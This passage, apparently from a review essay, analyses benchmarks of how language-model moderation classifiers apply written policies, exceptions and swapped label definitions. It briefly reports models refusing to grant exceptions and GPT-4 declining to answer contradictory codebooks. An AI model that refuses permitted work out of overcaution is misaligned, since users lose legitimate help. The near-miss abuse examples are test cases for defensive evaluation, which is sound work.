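| Policy in the prompt, no worked examples | 52.0 / 53.0 | 39.7 / 43.5 | 49.8 → 46.1 |
| Retrieved examples with the old labels | 64.6 / 63.4 | 47.6 / 47.0 | 64.9 → 53.8 |
| Llama Guard | 58.8 / 56.7 | 43.7 / 42.3 | 58.8 → 50.1 |
| Voting by past cases | 84.8 / 81.0 | 80.4 / 85.4 | 83.9 → 82.8 |

In the first row, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 12 points of precision and 10 points of recall on mid-risk posts after the policy change, despite having the policy in its prompt. This is direct evidence that the model can't apply written exemptions only if the prompt contained the new exemptions, which the paper leaves unclear. The main text describes the prompt as containing policy information, but the appendix states that the exemption rules were "used only to construct" the policy change, and the paper doesn't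 print the prompt. If the exemptions were missing, the model was applying the old policy while the researchers scored it against the new one, so its scores would have fallen however well it followed instructions.

Some arithmetic shows what to expect from a classifier that knows nothing of the change. Assume that the four levels are equally common, that a fifth of the test labels change, and that wrong verdicts are spread evenly over the other levels. A classifier with 58.8% recall would keep that rate on the unchanged posts. On the changed posts it would be right only when an earlier mistake happened to match the new label:

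0.8 × 58.8% + 0.2 × (41.2% ÷ 3) = 49.8%

Llama Guard scored 50.1% when the researchers translated its safety categories into the four levels. The method with old examples scored 53.8%, compared with the 54.2% the formula predicts. Both results are about what one would expect if the change had no effect on the verdicts. The model with the policy in its prompt scored 46.1%, compared with a predicted 43.2%. The difference might mean that the prompt contained the exemptions and the model applied a few of them. It might equally mean that the model was already rating harmless posts about heartbreak, which the new policy exempts, less severely than the old policy required.

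Llama Guard's precision on safe posts fell from 66.3% to 61.0% under the new policy, which doesn't fit the description of the policy change. If exemptions only lower risk levels, no safe post becomes unsafe, so a classifier whose verdicts stay the same can't become less precise when it calls a post safe. Either the researchers translated Llama Guard's categories differently for the new policy, or some labels changed in other ways. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether models apply written exemptions. To test that, the researchers would have to run the same prompt with and without the four exemptions and publish both versions.

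### Changing the cases instead of the rule

CaseLaw, the method that kept its accuracy, avoids the problem by not asking a model to interpret the exemption. A specially trained model first reduces each post to its most telling phrases, main claim, topic and type of expression. A second model turns this summary into a list of numbers, which a program uses to find the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 labelled posts. Each case counts as a vote for its label, but only if it is similar enough to the new post. The required similarity varies by case and is higher for cases whose risk is only implied. The post gets the label with the most votes, or goes to a human if no case qualifies.

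When the policy changes, moderators search the library for affected cases and relabel them, while the models and the voting procedure stay the same. This worked well on the benchmark, but the comparison with the prompted model is uneven. If the changed posts are spread evenly, CaseLaw had about 8,000 relabeled cases in its library of 40,000, while the prompted model had at most four new clauses. People had already decided how the exemptions applied to the library cases, and the system applied their decisions to similar posts.

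The method also needs many cases. Its mean F1 fell from 83.8% with 40,000 cases to 64.0% with 1,000. A small forum won't have thousands of relabelled posts when it first adds an exception.

Judging exceptions by similarity to past cases is also risky, because one sentence can decide whether an exception applies. In one post in the paper, the writer says a man slapped them during an argument, then asks whether all men are like that. The question arguably makes the post a generalisation about men, whereas without it the post might qualify as a factual statement about one person. Both versions would resemble many of the same past cases. Lu and colleagues report scores by risk level, but not separately for exempted posts and posts that narrowly miss an exemption, so it isn't clear how well the voting works on such pairs.

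### Does it matter that a rule is negative?

Halterman and Keith's prompts also contained instructions about the form of the answer. One was to write the name of the label "with no other text", but Mistral almost always added an explanation. Another was to use only the labels provided. Mistral broke this kind of rule in none of the 24 hand-checked BFRS answers but in 45% of the 62 manifesto answers, where it had to choose from 142 categories. It sometimes gave several labels or invented a new one.

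These findings concern text generation, not classification. A model can ignore "no other text" and still choose the right label, and the researchers' program took the first valid label in the answer. The failures are therefore weak evidence about whether a model would obey "do not infer intent", a rule that affects the verdict. They show that a model can follow a restriction with one codebook and break it with another.

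A researcher could test whether negative wording is itself a problem by writing one rule in two equivalent ways, such as "Do not flag profanity unless it targets a person" and "Flag profanity only if it targets a person." Both cover the same posts, so any consistent difference in the verdicts would come from the wording. Neither Halterman and Keith nor Lu and colleagues made this comparison, so their results give no reason to prefer either form. The rule about peacekeepers combines both forms by naming the right category as well as the wrong one. This may make it easier to apply than a bare exclusion like the elephant note, but the enriched codebook experiment didn't test it separately.

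*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) tested language models on a different task, structured decisions about whether to depart from a policy, and found that without further training they "overwhelmingly refuse to grant exceptions". A moderation classifier usually has a written exception in its prompt, so applying the exception is part of following the policy. If the forum had written no exception for quoted abuse, a model would be right to flag it. The finding is a reason to write exceptions down instead of relying on a model's common sense, but it doesn't show that models ignore written ones.

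### Exceptions that let too much through

An exception that the model applies too widely does as much damage as one it ignores, and the damage is harder to see. Victims complain when a model ignores the exception for quoted abuse and their reports disappear, whereas abusive posts that it wrongly exempts stay up and never reach a moderator's queue. This problem may explain some of the correct flags lost in the Bluesky experiment, although the details there mixed exceptions with other rules.

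Exceptions also offer abusive users a disguise. Someone who knows that the forum allows quoted abuse can present an insult as a quotation. The forum should therefore test its exception on near misses, such as these:

- "As my uncle would say, you're a worthless idiot." This is a quotation, but it reports nothing and insults the reader.
- "Can a moderator step in? This worthless idiot keeps posting." The post asks for help, but the insult is the poster's own.
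- "He called me a worthless idiot, which is rich coming from a pathetic liar." The quoted insult falls under the exception, but the new one doesn't.

All three should be flagged. A model that allows them is probably responding to surface signs of a report rather than the condition in the exception. The forum should also test the same posts under a policy without the exception, because a model that allows them under both policies is misapplying the main rule.

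Failures to apply an exception should be counted separately from cases where the model applies it too broadly. In the forum's earlier trial, adding the exception removed 38 of 56 wrong flags and 2 of 24 correct ones. If all 56 wrong flags were on quoted abuse, the model failed to apply the exception in 18 of 56 cases, or 32%, and wrongly applied it to 2 of the 24 violations it had been catching, or 8%. The forum avoided 19 wrong flags for each additional violation it missed. If it considers one missed attack worse than 19 wrong flags, it should use the definition without the exception or write a narrower exception.

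## What happens when a definition contradicts the model's own idea of the category?

A model can reach a correct verdict by following either the definition or its own prior, and the verdict shows which only when the two disagree. Suppose the forum redefines harassment as "three or more insulting messages to the same person", and a user posts a single insult, "You worthless idiot." Under the new definition, the model should allow the post, but its prior still favours flagging it, so the verdict shows which one the model followed.

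Researchers create this conflict by giving a label a broader or narrower definition, or by giving it another label's definition, such as putting the description of harassment under the name "spam". Models appear to follow the new definition fairly well when it is only broader or narrower, but very poorly when it comes from another label.

### Broader and narrower definitions

Casanova and colleagues tested substituted definitions on nine models, ranging from Mistral-7B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. All nine are now more than a year old. The models judged texts from five datasets: two of tweets and one each of game chat, comments on Fox News articles and forum comments. Each dataset has its own definition of what counts as toxic, hateful or offensive.

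The researchers sampled 1,000 texts for each model and dataset. They began with a prompt that only named the task, then added the dataset's own definition, four worked examples, or both. They also tried software that selects examples automatically. Finally, they replaced the dataset's definition with one written for a different dataset.

The dataset's own definition raised mean accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. The borrowed definitions had a clearer effect on how often the models flagged texts. The gap in the table is the flag rate minus the share of texts that count as violations in the dataset, in percentage points.

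| Borrowed definition | What it covers | Gap | Verdicts changed from the name-only prompt | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter hate speech | Hatred or insults based on group identity | −12.1 | 23.1% | 88.1% |
| Fox News hate speech | Threats or demeaning language based on identity | −7.2 | 17.5% | 90.6% |
| GameTox toxicity | Insults, threats, extremism and other offensive messages | +0.5 | 15.4% | 86.5% |
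| OLID offensive language | Insults, threats and any profanity | +5.1 | 10.9% | 89.1% |
| General toxicity | Rude comments likely to make someone leave | +8.8 | 9.2% | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity | Open or veiled insults, including sarcasm | +13.1 | 13.3% | 88.5% |

Judged by the dataset's labels, the models flagged too little with the two narrow definitions and too much with the two broadest. These count as errors only because the labels are based on another definition. A model that follows a narrow definition should flag less, so the differences are evidence that the models responded to the definitions. They don't show that the models applied each criterion correctly, since a strict-sounding definition might make a model more reluctant to flag anything.

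The models also gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The mean was 87.0% with the name alone and stayed between 85.0% and 90.6% with the borrowed definitions. An operator therefore can't rely on low confidence to detect a wrong definition in a policy. The scores may reflect confidence in the verdict under the definition given, so they aren't necessarily a fault in the model.

Casanova and colleagues also report that the Fox News definition, at 82.6% accuracy, slightly outperformed the matching definitions. The comparison is uneven because this score covers only the other four datasets, leaving out the Fox News comments, where the definition does not count as borrowed. Those comments are among the harder texts. For the six models with a published breakdown, excluding them raises name-only accuracy by 1.8 points, more than the Fox News definition's 0.6-point advantage.

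### Why do most initial mistakes survive?

A definition can change many of a model's verdicts without correcting most of its mistakes. Casanova and colleagues found that fuller prompts corrected 34.8% of the mistakes models made with the name-only prompt, ranging from 27.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2% for Mistral-Small-24B. The fuller prompts corrected 51.8% of mistakes made with 60% to 70% confidence, but only 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence.

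The 34.8% reflects more than the effect of good instructions. Every model's error count in the paper is a multiple of eight, which matches three helpful prompts (the dataset's definition, the examples, and both together) plus five borrowed definitions. So more than half of the attempted corrections seem to have used a definition that didn't belong to the dataset.

The published figures allow an estimate for the matching definition alone. It changed 11.3% of verdicts and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. Since there are only two possible verdicts, every change either corrects a mistake or creates one:

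- corrected: (11.3 + 1.7) ÷ 2 = 6.5% of all verdicts
- spoiled: (11.3 − 1.7) ÷ 2 = 4.8% of all verdicts

The name-only prompt got 19.7% of verdicts wrong. Even the right definition corrected only about 33% of those mistakes (the rescue rate), and it made about 6% of the correct verdicts wrong (the corruption rate). It therefore created almost three new mistakes for every four it fixed.

Repeated correction didn't work better. In a separate test on six of the models, the researchers first added worked examples, then the definition, and finally a request to reconsider, while showing each model its previous answers. The models had corrected 7.5% of their mistakes after the first step, 16.3% after the second and 18.7% after the third. By the end, they had corrected 8.5% of the mistakes they made with more than 90% confidence. Seeing their earlier answers may have encouraged the models to repeat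 them, so it is probably better to put the definition in the first prompt than to try to correct an answer afterwards.

Some of these "mistakes" may be annotation errors. If a dataset labels a harmless comment as toxic, a model that confidently allows it will count as wrong whatever the prompt. The researchers repeated the analysis on a dataset designed to reduce bias in the labelling of language associated with particular groups, and rescue rates were 24.9% to 38.2%. This makes that bias an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out ordinary labelling errors.

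### Does it help if the model already agrees?

If priors are hard to overcome, an operator might look for a model whose prior is already close to the policy. To measure how close it is, Casanova and colleagues propose asking the model to describe in its own words what belongs in a category, such as toxic content. A separate program, an encoder, converts this description and the dataset's definition into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the score is the similarity between the lists. They averaged scores from six encoders so that the result wouldn't depend on any one of them.

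They then added a sixth dataset and compared the scores with name-only accuracy for 54 pairs of model and dataset. Because some datasets are easier than others, they removed the differences between datasets before testing whether models with closer descriptions are more accurate on the same dataset. The partial correlation was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), so the similarity score accounts for about a sixth of the remaining variation in accuracy (0.41² ≈ 0.17). Three measures of whether a model had memorised the texts showed no positive relationship.

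The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. It supports using the score to shortlist models, but it doesn't prove that a closer prior causes better verdicts. A generally stronger model may both write a better description and classify more accurately, and the analysis controls for the dataset but not for the model's overall ability. Establishing a cause would require changing a model's concept of toxicity without changing its other abilities.

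### Moving definitions between labels

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* describes a harsher test, in which the researchers leave every definition unchanged but attach it to a different label. Here is how that would look for a forum with three labels.

| Label | Usual definition | Definition in the test |
|---|---|---|
| HARASSMENT | Insults aimed at a person | Posts unrelated to the forum's subject |
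| SPAM | Unwanted advertising | Insults aimed at a person |
| OFF-TOPIC | Posts unrelated to the forum's subject | Unwanted advertising |

For "You worthless idiot", the answer SPAM matches the definition in the prompt and HARASSMENT matches the original label. OFF-TOPIC matches neither.

The test used the three codebooks from *Codebook LLMs*, which cover protest events, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos. Mistral-7B classified 1,000 documents from each under ten different rearrangements. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B classified 200 under one rearrangement. The table shows the percentage of valid answers of each kind.

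| Codebook | Model | Matched the definition | Matched the original label | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest events (8 labels) | Mistral-7B | 10.75 | 55.80 | 32.35 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5 | 57.0 | 18.5 |
| Political violence (12 labels) | Mistral-7B | 12.87 | 20.93 | 65.34 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5 | 45.0 | 30.5 |
| Manifestos (49 labels) | Mistral-7B | 3.24 | 30.25 | 57.94 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 |

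Choosing labels at random would match the definition 12.5% of the time for protests, 8.3% for political violence and 2.0% for manifestos, so Mistral was close to chance on all three. On the protest reports, it mostly kept giving the original labels, but on political violence it rarely matched either the definition or the original label. With the ordinary codebook, it reaches an F1 of about 0.55 on that task (averaged over categories, weighted by their frequency), so the rearrangement disrupted its answers even though it didn't make Mistral follow the definitions.

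The models differed more in a smaller rearrangement, in which the researchers swapped only the definitions of "assassination" and "terrorism". About half of the documents belonged to one of these two categories, and a model that ignored the swap would lose most of its correct answers on that half. Scored against the new definitions, Mistral's F1 fell to 0.245, from 0.548 with the ordinary codebook. Llama-3.3-70B's fell only from 0.704 to 0.562, so it must have followed the swapped definitions in many cases. The names of the other ten categories kept their usual meanings, which may have made the swap easier to handle than a complete reshuffle.

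Training the models on labelled examples (fine-tuning) made them more likely to keep the original labels. The researchers trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each dataset and repeated the test. Matches with the original label rose in all six cases, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Matches with the supplied definition fell for both models on protest events and rose reliably in only one case, by 2.0 points for Llama on manifestos. Yet fine-tuning improved every model's score with the ordinary codebook. The human labels used for training always agreed with the usual names, so a model could learn the task without learning to use the definitions. A forum that fine-tunes a model on old decisions may therefore get better verdicts today, but the model may be less likely to follow a new definition when the forum redefines a category. The same audit found that worked examples redirected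 labels more strongly than definitions did.

### Older evidence from four models

In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) also tested GPT-4, LLaMA-3, Phi-3 and Mistral-7B after moving definitions between labels. The tasks included deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and sorting posts into hate speech, offensive and normal. The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance.

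With the right definitions, GPT-4 scored 0.83 on the sentence task and 0.42 on hate speech. With misplaced definitions, it averaged 0.74 and 0.27. The size of the drop on the sentence task suggests that GPT-4 usually kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels, although the paper interprets such drops as heavy reliance on the supplied definitions. The scoring appears to use the original labels, because the paper counts an answer that follows a misplaced definition as a misclassification. A perfect classifier that always followed the misplaced definitions would therefore average about −0.2 on the sentence task, far below GPT-4's 0.74.

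GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer when the researchers wrote definitions that flatly contradicted the labels, such as defining "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true. The other three models answered anyway.

Correct definitions didn't always help either. Adding them lowered GPT-4's score on the sentence task from 0.86 to 0.80 and raised its hate speech score from 0.33 to 0.36. The second change is too small to mean much, since GPT-4's hate speech score with correct definitions ranged from 0.36 to 0.44 across the paper's experiments.

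### Why breadth is easier to change than a name

These results are compatible because the experiments require different things of the model. Under almost any definition of toxicity, a vicious insult based on someone's religion is toxic and a recipe isn't. A narrower definition changes the verdict on cases in between, such as ordinary rudeness, and a model can apply it while keeping the familiar meaning of "toxic". Moving definitions between labels removes this overlap, because the model then has to label an insult "spam", which conflicts with all its associations with the word.

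The number of labels may matter too. Casanova and colleagues gave the models only two verdicts to choose from, so a general shift towards leniency could look like following the definition. In the label audit, the model had to match each document to one of many descriptions and then copy an unexpected name. It could fail by misreading the definition or by reverting to the familiar name when writing the answer, and the results can't show which happened.

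The forum's redefinition of harassment as repeated insults falls somewhere between these cases. It keeps part of the ordinary meaning but excludes the most typical example, a single blunt insult. The toxicity results suggest that the model would flag fewer posts under the new definition but would still wrongly flag many with high confidence.

### Is the test too strange to matter?

No sensible policy describes insults under the heading "spam". A careful human might assume the codebook had a misprint and use the labels in their ordinary sense. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* used a similar test and acknowledges that the test doesn't represent realistic revisions. Failing it therefore doesn't show that a model would ignore an ordinary edit.

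A more realistic test uses concepts that experts define differently. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) collected 25 published definitions of six concepts: protest, assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. For instance, some datasets count labour strikes as protests and others exclude them. Three recent models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, judged the same texts under competing definitions of each concept. The models could include a text, exclude it or answer that the text lacked the information needed to decide.

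Any change of wording can alter some verdicts, so the researchers also paraphrased several definitions without changing their rules. Paraphrases changed 1.4% to 22.2% of verdicts on average, depending on the concept and model. Competing definitions changed 2.9% to 61.0%, which was 1.8 to 7.0 times as many as the paraphrases changed for the same concept and model. The models therefore responded to the definitions' rules as well as their wording.

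The highest figure, from Claude Sonnet 5 on fake news, is misleading because Sonnet gave nearly every text the same label under five of the six prompts, so changing the definition could switch almost the whole set at once. The texts were single-sentence claims, and some definitions depended on facts about the news outlet. The assassination results are a better illustration. The two most similar definitions produced different verdicts on 19.5% to 29.2% of texts, depending on the model, and the two least similar did so on 48.1% to 64.2%.

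Results for hate speech changed least, but this may be due more to the texts than to the strength of the models' priors. The researchers drew 600 comments at random from a collection in which, by Casanova and colleagues' count, only 8% are toxic, so most of the comments would be harmless under any definition. For protest and assassination, they deliberately included borderline cases, which would make the definition matter more often.

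The study also tested a real policy revision. Replacing the Crowd Counting Consortium's 2021 definition of protest with its 2024 version lowered the share of texts the models included by 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points. Such a revision is much closer to an ordinary moderation edit than swapping the names "protest" and "rally" would be.

Mamaev and colleagues measured whether verdicts changed, but did not establish which verdict was right under each definition. A model could therefore change its answers on the wrong texts and still look responsive. In a separate check, the models correctly answered at least 48 of 50 questions about the rules for protest and assassination, so they could state what the definitions required, but applying a rule to a messy news report is harder than answering questions about the rule.

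A model can accept a new meaning for a word, so an inability to do so does not fully explain the difficulty with swapped labels. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another and complete a sentence. For example, if "letter" means "mouse", the sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray ..." should end in "letter". Across 870 word pairs, the average probability of the redefined word rose from 0% to 59%, while that of the usual word fell from 18% to 2%.

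The model was told explicitly that the word had changed meaning, whereas the codebook tests rearranged definitions without comment. A policy writer who uses a familiar word in an unusual sense might therefore do well to say so. But one later sentence that used "mouse" in the ordinary way was enough to make the model prefer "mouse" as the ending again. The experiment tested only sentence completion in a single model, so it is not yet clear whether the same thing happens when a forum post uses a word that the policy has redefined.

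The realistic tests give more reason for optimism about ordinary edits than the swapped labels do, but a responsive model can only apply the definition it receives. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, separate errors caused by an incomplete definition from errors in applying it. If the forum's definition doesn't say whether a single insult counts, the model falls back on its own idea of the category, and a more accurate model won't remove the resulting bias. The forum can fix this by completing the definition.

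### Do neutral label names help?

If a familiar name gets in the way of an unusual definition, the forum could call its category "Rule 4" instead of "harassment". In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith replaced the category names in the political violence codebook with generic ones such as "LABEL_1". Both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did worse, which shows that the original names had been helping them. In another experiment with Mistral, the researchers first removed other parts of the codebook, then found that the score improved when they also removed the definitions and left only the names.

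The loss can be modest, however. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, the four small models had an accuracy of 0.612 with the short definitions and the usual names. Their F1 was 0.566 with neutral names but 0.105 with swapped names. Prompts that had worked examples but no full definitions reached 0.152 with neutral names, so much of the performance depended on the definitions once the names carried no meaning. The prompts still mentioned some of the original names in the instructions and definitions, so neither the neutral nor the swapped score isolates the effect of a name.

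All of these definitions matched the usual label names, so replacing the names could only remove useful information. Neutral names should help more when a definition departs from ordinary usage. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* tested this by swapping two definitions in each codebook while the worked examples still followed the old labels. On protest events, neutral names raised F1 against the new definitions from 0.221 to 0.480 for Mistral-7B and from 0.279 to 0.454 for Llama-3.3-70B. They added at most 0.03 for either model on political violence, and helped only Llama-3.3-70B on manifestos.

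The forum therefore has little reason to rename "harassment" while its definition stays close to everyday usage. For the rule about three or more messages, a neutral name is worth trying, although the word "insulting" in the definition could still lead the model to apply its own idea of harassment. Neutral names also prevent a model from choosing a label just because the label's name appears in the text. Mistral labelled one protest report "rally", apparently because the word appeared in the first sentence, although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

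## Does the verdict flip when a rule is removed or reversed?

Mamaev and colleagues showed that verdicts change when the definition changes, but they did not show whether the verdicts change correctly. Policy pairs test both by having the model judge the same item under two policies that require opposite verdicts.

### Why pairs are stricter than accuracy

When the forum's model judges the "worthless idiot" post under the definition alone and then with the exception for quoted abuse added, it can give one of four pairs of verdicts.

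| Definition alone | With the exception | Verdicts right | Pair right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Allow | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Flag | Flag | 1 of 2 | No |
| Allow | Allow | 1 of 2 | No |
| Allow | Flag | 0 of 2 | No |

Coin tosses land in each row equally often and so get 25% of pairs right, while a model that never changes its verdict gets none, although both are 50% accurate. Over a set of such pairs,

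accuracy = 50% + (share of pairs right − share of pairs reversed) ÷ 2

where a reversed pair is one with both verdicts wrong, as in the last row. An accuracy of 60% could therefore come from a model that gets 20% of pairs right and repeats its verdict on all the others. It could also come from a model that changes its verdict every time, with 60% of pairs right and 40% reversed. There is less room for such differences at high accuracy, since a model that is 90% accurate must get at least 80% of pairs right.

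### Images under 28 policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (July 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, which combines 265 images and 28 policies into 2,000 test cases. The policies cover seven risk categories, including nudity, violence and privacy, and each is written for a particular setting. For example, a social media policy allows nudity in classical art, while a family policy flags it. Almost every image is tested under at least one policy that requires the model to flag it and at least one that requires the model to allow it.

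Three models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows a licence plate or is a work of art, and the majority answer became an attribute of the image. A program then applied each policy to these attributes as a logical rule, so the researchers didn't need to label each image separately for each policy. The social media policy on privacy, for instance, flags an image if it shows an identity document or bank card, or a phone number or address.

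The benchmark's pair score starts from one image in one category:

score = pairs with both verdicts right ÷ all pairs of policies that require opposite verdicts

The overall score is the average over all images and categories with at least one such pair, so an image tested under many policies doesn't count for more. If two policies require a flag and two don't, there are four pairs. A model that gets one of the four verdicts wrong is 75% accurate but gets only two of the four pairs right.

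The researchers tested existing models on two halves of the benchmark, which use different policies. The table gives the averages, in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |

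Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but gets almost no pairs right. Judging by its scores on the first half, it flagged about 97% of cases, whatever the policy. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 67% when half the cases are violations, so a model can get a respectable F1 without applying the policy.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores below the 25% expected from coin tosses, mostly because it often gave the same verdict twice in a pair. This doesn't mean that it follows policies worse than a coin. A coin would get both verdicts wrong as often as it got both right, whereas Claude, with an accuracy of 57.3%, was right more often than wrong. Applying the accuracy formula to its scores gives an estimate that it repeated its verdict in about three quarters of pairs. This is approximate because the pair score and the accuracy weight the images differently.

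Human reviewers who didn't see the labels were 88% accurate on one half and 90% on the other. Their average of 89% should be compared with Gemini's 74.2% accuracy, not its 50.6% pair score. If the reviewers had judged every image under one policy of each kind, 89% accuracy would mean they got at least 78% of pairs right.

### What else can cause a failed pair?

A model can fail a pair because it misreads the image. If it overlooks a small licence plate, it will allow the photo both under a policy that permits licence plates and under one that forbids them, which looks the same as ignoring the policy. The researchers could tell misreading the image apart from ignoring the policy by asking each tested model the factual questions about the image before asking for a verdict.

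The labels may also contain mistakes. The three models that described the images all agreed on 97.5% of the attributes, but they could all make the same mistakes. Human auditors judged 95% of the labels they checked to be reasonable.

Each prompt also contains seven policies, and the model should flag an image that breaks any of them, so it has to clear an acceptable image under all seven. If it wrongly found a violation 3% of the time for each policy, independently, it would correctly allow only 81% of acceptable images (0.97⁷). The pair score counts only whether the model flagged the image, so a model can get credit for flagging it under the wrong policy. The formula also allows the other six policies to differ within a pair, so one of those differences could change the verdict. The score is therefore a better measure of how a model handles all seven policies together than of how it handles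 one edited clause.

### A reversed privacy rule

One policy in the benchmark, for a bank's identity-check page, reverses an ordinary privacy rule. Most privacy policies flag photos of passports and bank cards, but this one allows only those photos and flags everything else, including selfies and landscapes, as invalid input.

The benchmark has 150 privacy cases under this policy. The smallest models rarely flagged anything in this half of the benchmark and got almost none of these cases right, so the correct verdict must almost always have been to flag the image. Gemini 3 Flash got 92% of the cases right, GPT-5.4 got 51%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 17% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 13%.

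Misreading the image is a less likely explanation here, because it is usually obvious that a landscape contains no passport. Gemini also wasn't flagging everything, since it was 89% accurate on the nudity cases in the same half, nearly all of which it should have allowed. It seems Gemini could apply a rule that contradicts the usual idea of a privacy violation, while Claude mostly could not. These cases don't count towards the pair score, because that half of the benchmark has no other privacy policy to pair them with.

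### An earlier test with five policies

Piao, Yan and colleagues (*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, March 2026) tested models on the same images under five policies, ranging from one that allows everything to one that forbids even a kiss. They used about 60 unsafe images and a copy of each, edited to remove only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators labelled every image under each policy.

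Piao and colleagues scored each policy separately, which can hide a model's failure to adapt when the policy changes. GLM-4V-9B reached an F1 of 73% under the strictest policy, the best result of any existing model they tested. But 59% of the images violate that policy, so a program that flags everything would reach an F1 of 74%. Under the most permissive policy, GLM-4V-9B flagged every image and its accuracy was 0%, so it was probably flagging nearly everything under the strictest policy too. Llama Guard showed the opposite pattern, scoring 100% under the most permissive policy and 0% under the strictest.

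The permissive policy is also less clear than its labels suggest. Its text permits offensive and shocking speech but prohibits content that breaks "other policies, such as incitement to violence". The annotators labeled every image as allowed, though a careful reader might still flag some of them. PolicyShiftBench covers more policies and newer models, and its pair score directly shows when a model gives the same verdict regardless of the policy.

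### Deleting only the broken rule

A simpler test on text is to delete a rule and see whether the model stops enforcing it. Suppose the forum forbids insults, advertising and posts about politics, and the model flags the post "You worthless idiot." If the forum then deletes only the rule against insults, the model should allow the post.

In May 2026, Li, Zhao and Xiao tested this in *LPG* on conversations that each came with a list of rules. In one condition, they deleted only the rules the conversation broke, so the correct verdict changed from flag to allow. In another, they deleted the whole list. Their scores with the full list match those they report for a modified version of DynaBench, the test set published with the DynaGuard models. Conversations in DynaBench have about 14 rules on average. *SafePyramid* (2026), which introduces another benchmark, gives "Never use emojis" as an example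 of such a rule.

| Model | F1 with the full list | Verdicts that changed correctly to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 55% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 57% | 36% |

Of the three models, DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply custom rules, most often kept flagging conversations after the relevant rule was removed. Li and colleagues conclude that models like it rely on preconceptions about the content. But when the researchers deleted the whole list of rules, all three models allowed nearly everything and F1 fell below 6%, so the content alone rarely made DynaGuard flag a conversation. Perhaps it applied one of the remaining rules too broadly, or treated being given any list of rules as a sign of a violation. The researchers could check by asking it to name the rule each flagged conversation broke.

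Some of these flags may be right. If a forum deletes "No insults" but keeps "Be respectful", an insult still breaks the rules. The test depends on the original labels naming every rule a conversation breaks.

The percentages are also not pair scores. The paper doesn't specify whether they cover all violations or only those the model had flagged with the full list. The second reading fits the other results better. If the data are the modified DynaBench, the published accuracy and F1 imply that Qwen3-4B correctly flagged about 7 in every 100 conversations. A smaller version of DynaGuard correctly flagged 23, so Qwen3-4B must have missed at least 70% of the violations. If the percentages covered all violations, Qwen3-4B should have allowed at least 70% of them after the deletion, because it already allowed that many before.

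On this reading, a pair is complete only if the model flags the conversation when given the full list and allows it after the deletion. Multiplying the rates for these two steps gives the number of complete pairs per 100 conversations.

| Model | Correctly flagged at first | Share then allowed | Complete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 64% | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 21 | 82% | 18 |
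| DynaGuard-8B | 18 | 36% | 7 |

DynaGuard-8B now comes out ahead of Qwen3-4B without reasoning, because it catches far more violations in the first place. It is still weak after a rule is deleted, which matters to any operator who withdraws one. But the 64% and 36% come from different sets of conversations, and Qwen3-4B may have flagged only the most blatant violations.

### Strict and lenient policies for text

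Making the whole policy stricter or more lenient is a larger change than deleting one rule. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using 200 transcripts of AI agents (models that carry out tasks such as handling a user's files or accounts). Their strict and lenient policies cover the same six kinds of harm. The strict policy flags any sharing of user data unless the user authorised that exact recipient. The lenient policy flags it only when the agent had clear evidence that the user had not authorised the recipient, or when the sharing causes significant harm.

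| Model | Verdicts that changed | Strict flag, lenient allow | Strict allow, lenient flag | Changed when rerunning an identical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 | 0.7% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed, all but one changed in the expected direction, so these models do respond to the written policy. Random variation is far too small to explain the changes, judging by the last column, although that column comes from a different base policy.

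The models may be responding to only a small part of the policy, though. The strict policy also tells the model to flag when in doubt, and the lenient one tells it to lean towards allowing borderline cases. A model could produce the same pattern by following that instruction and ignoring the details about authorisation and harm.

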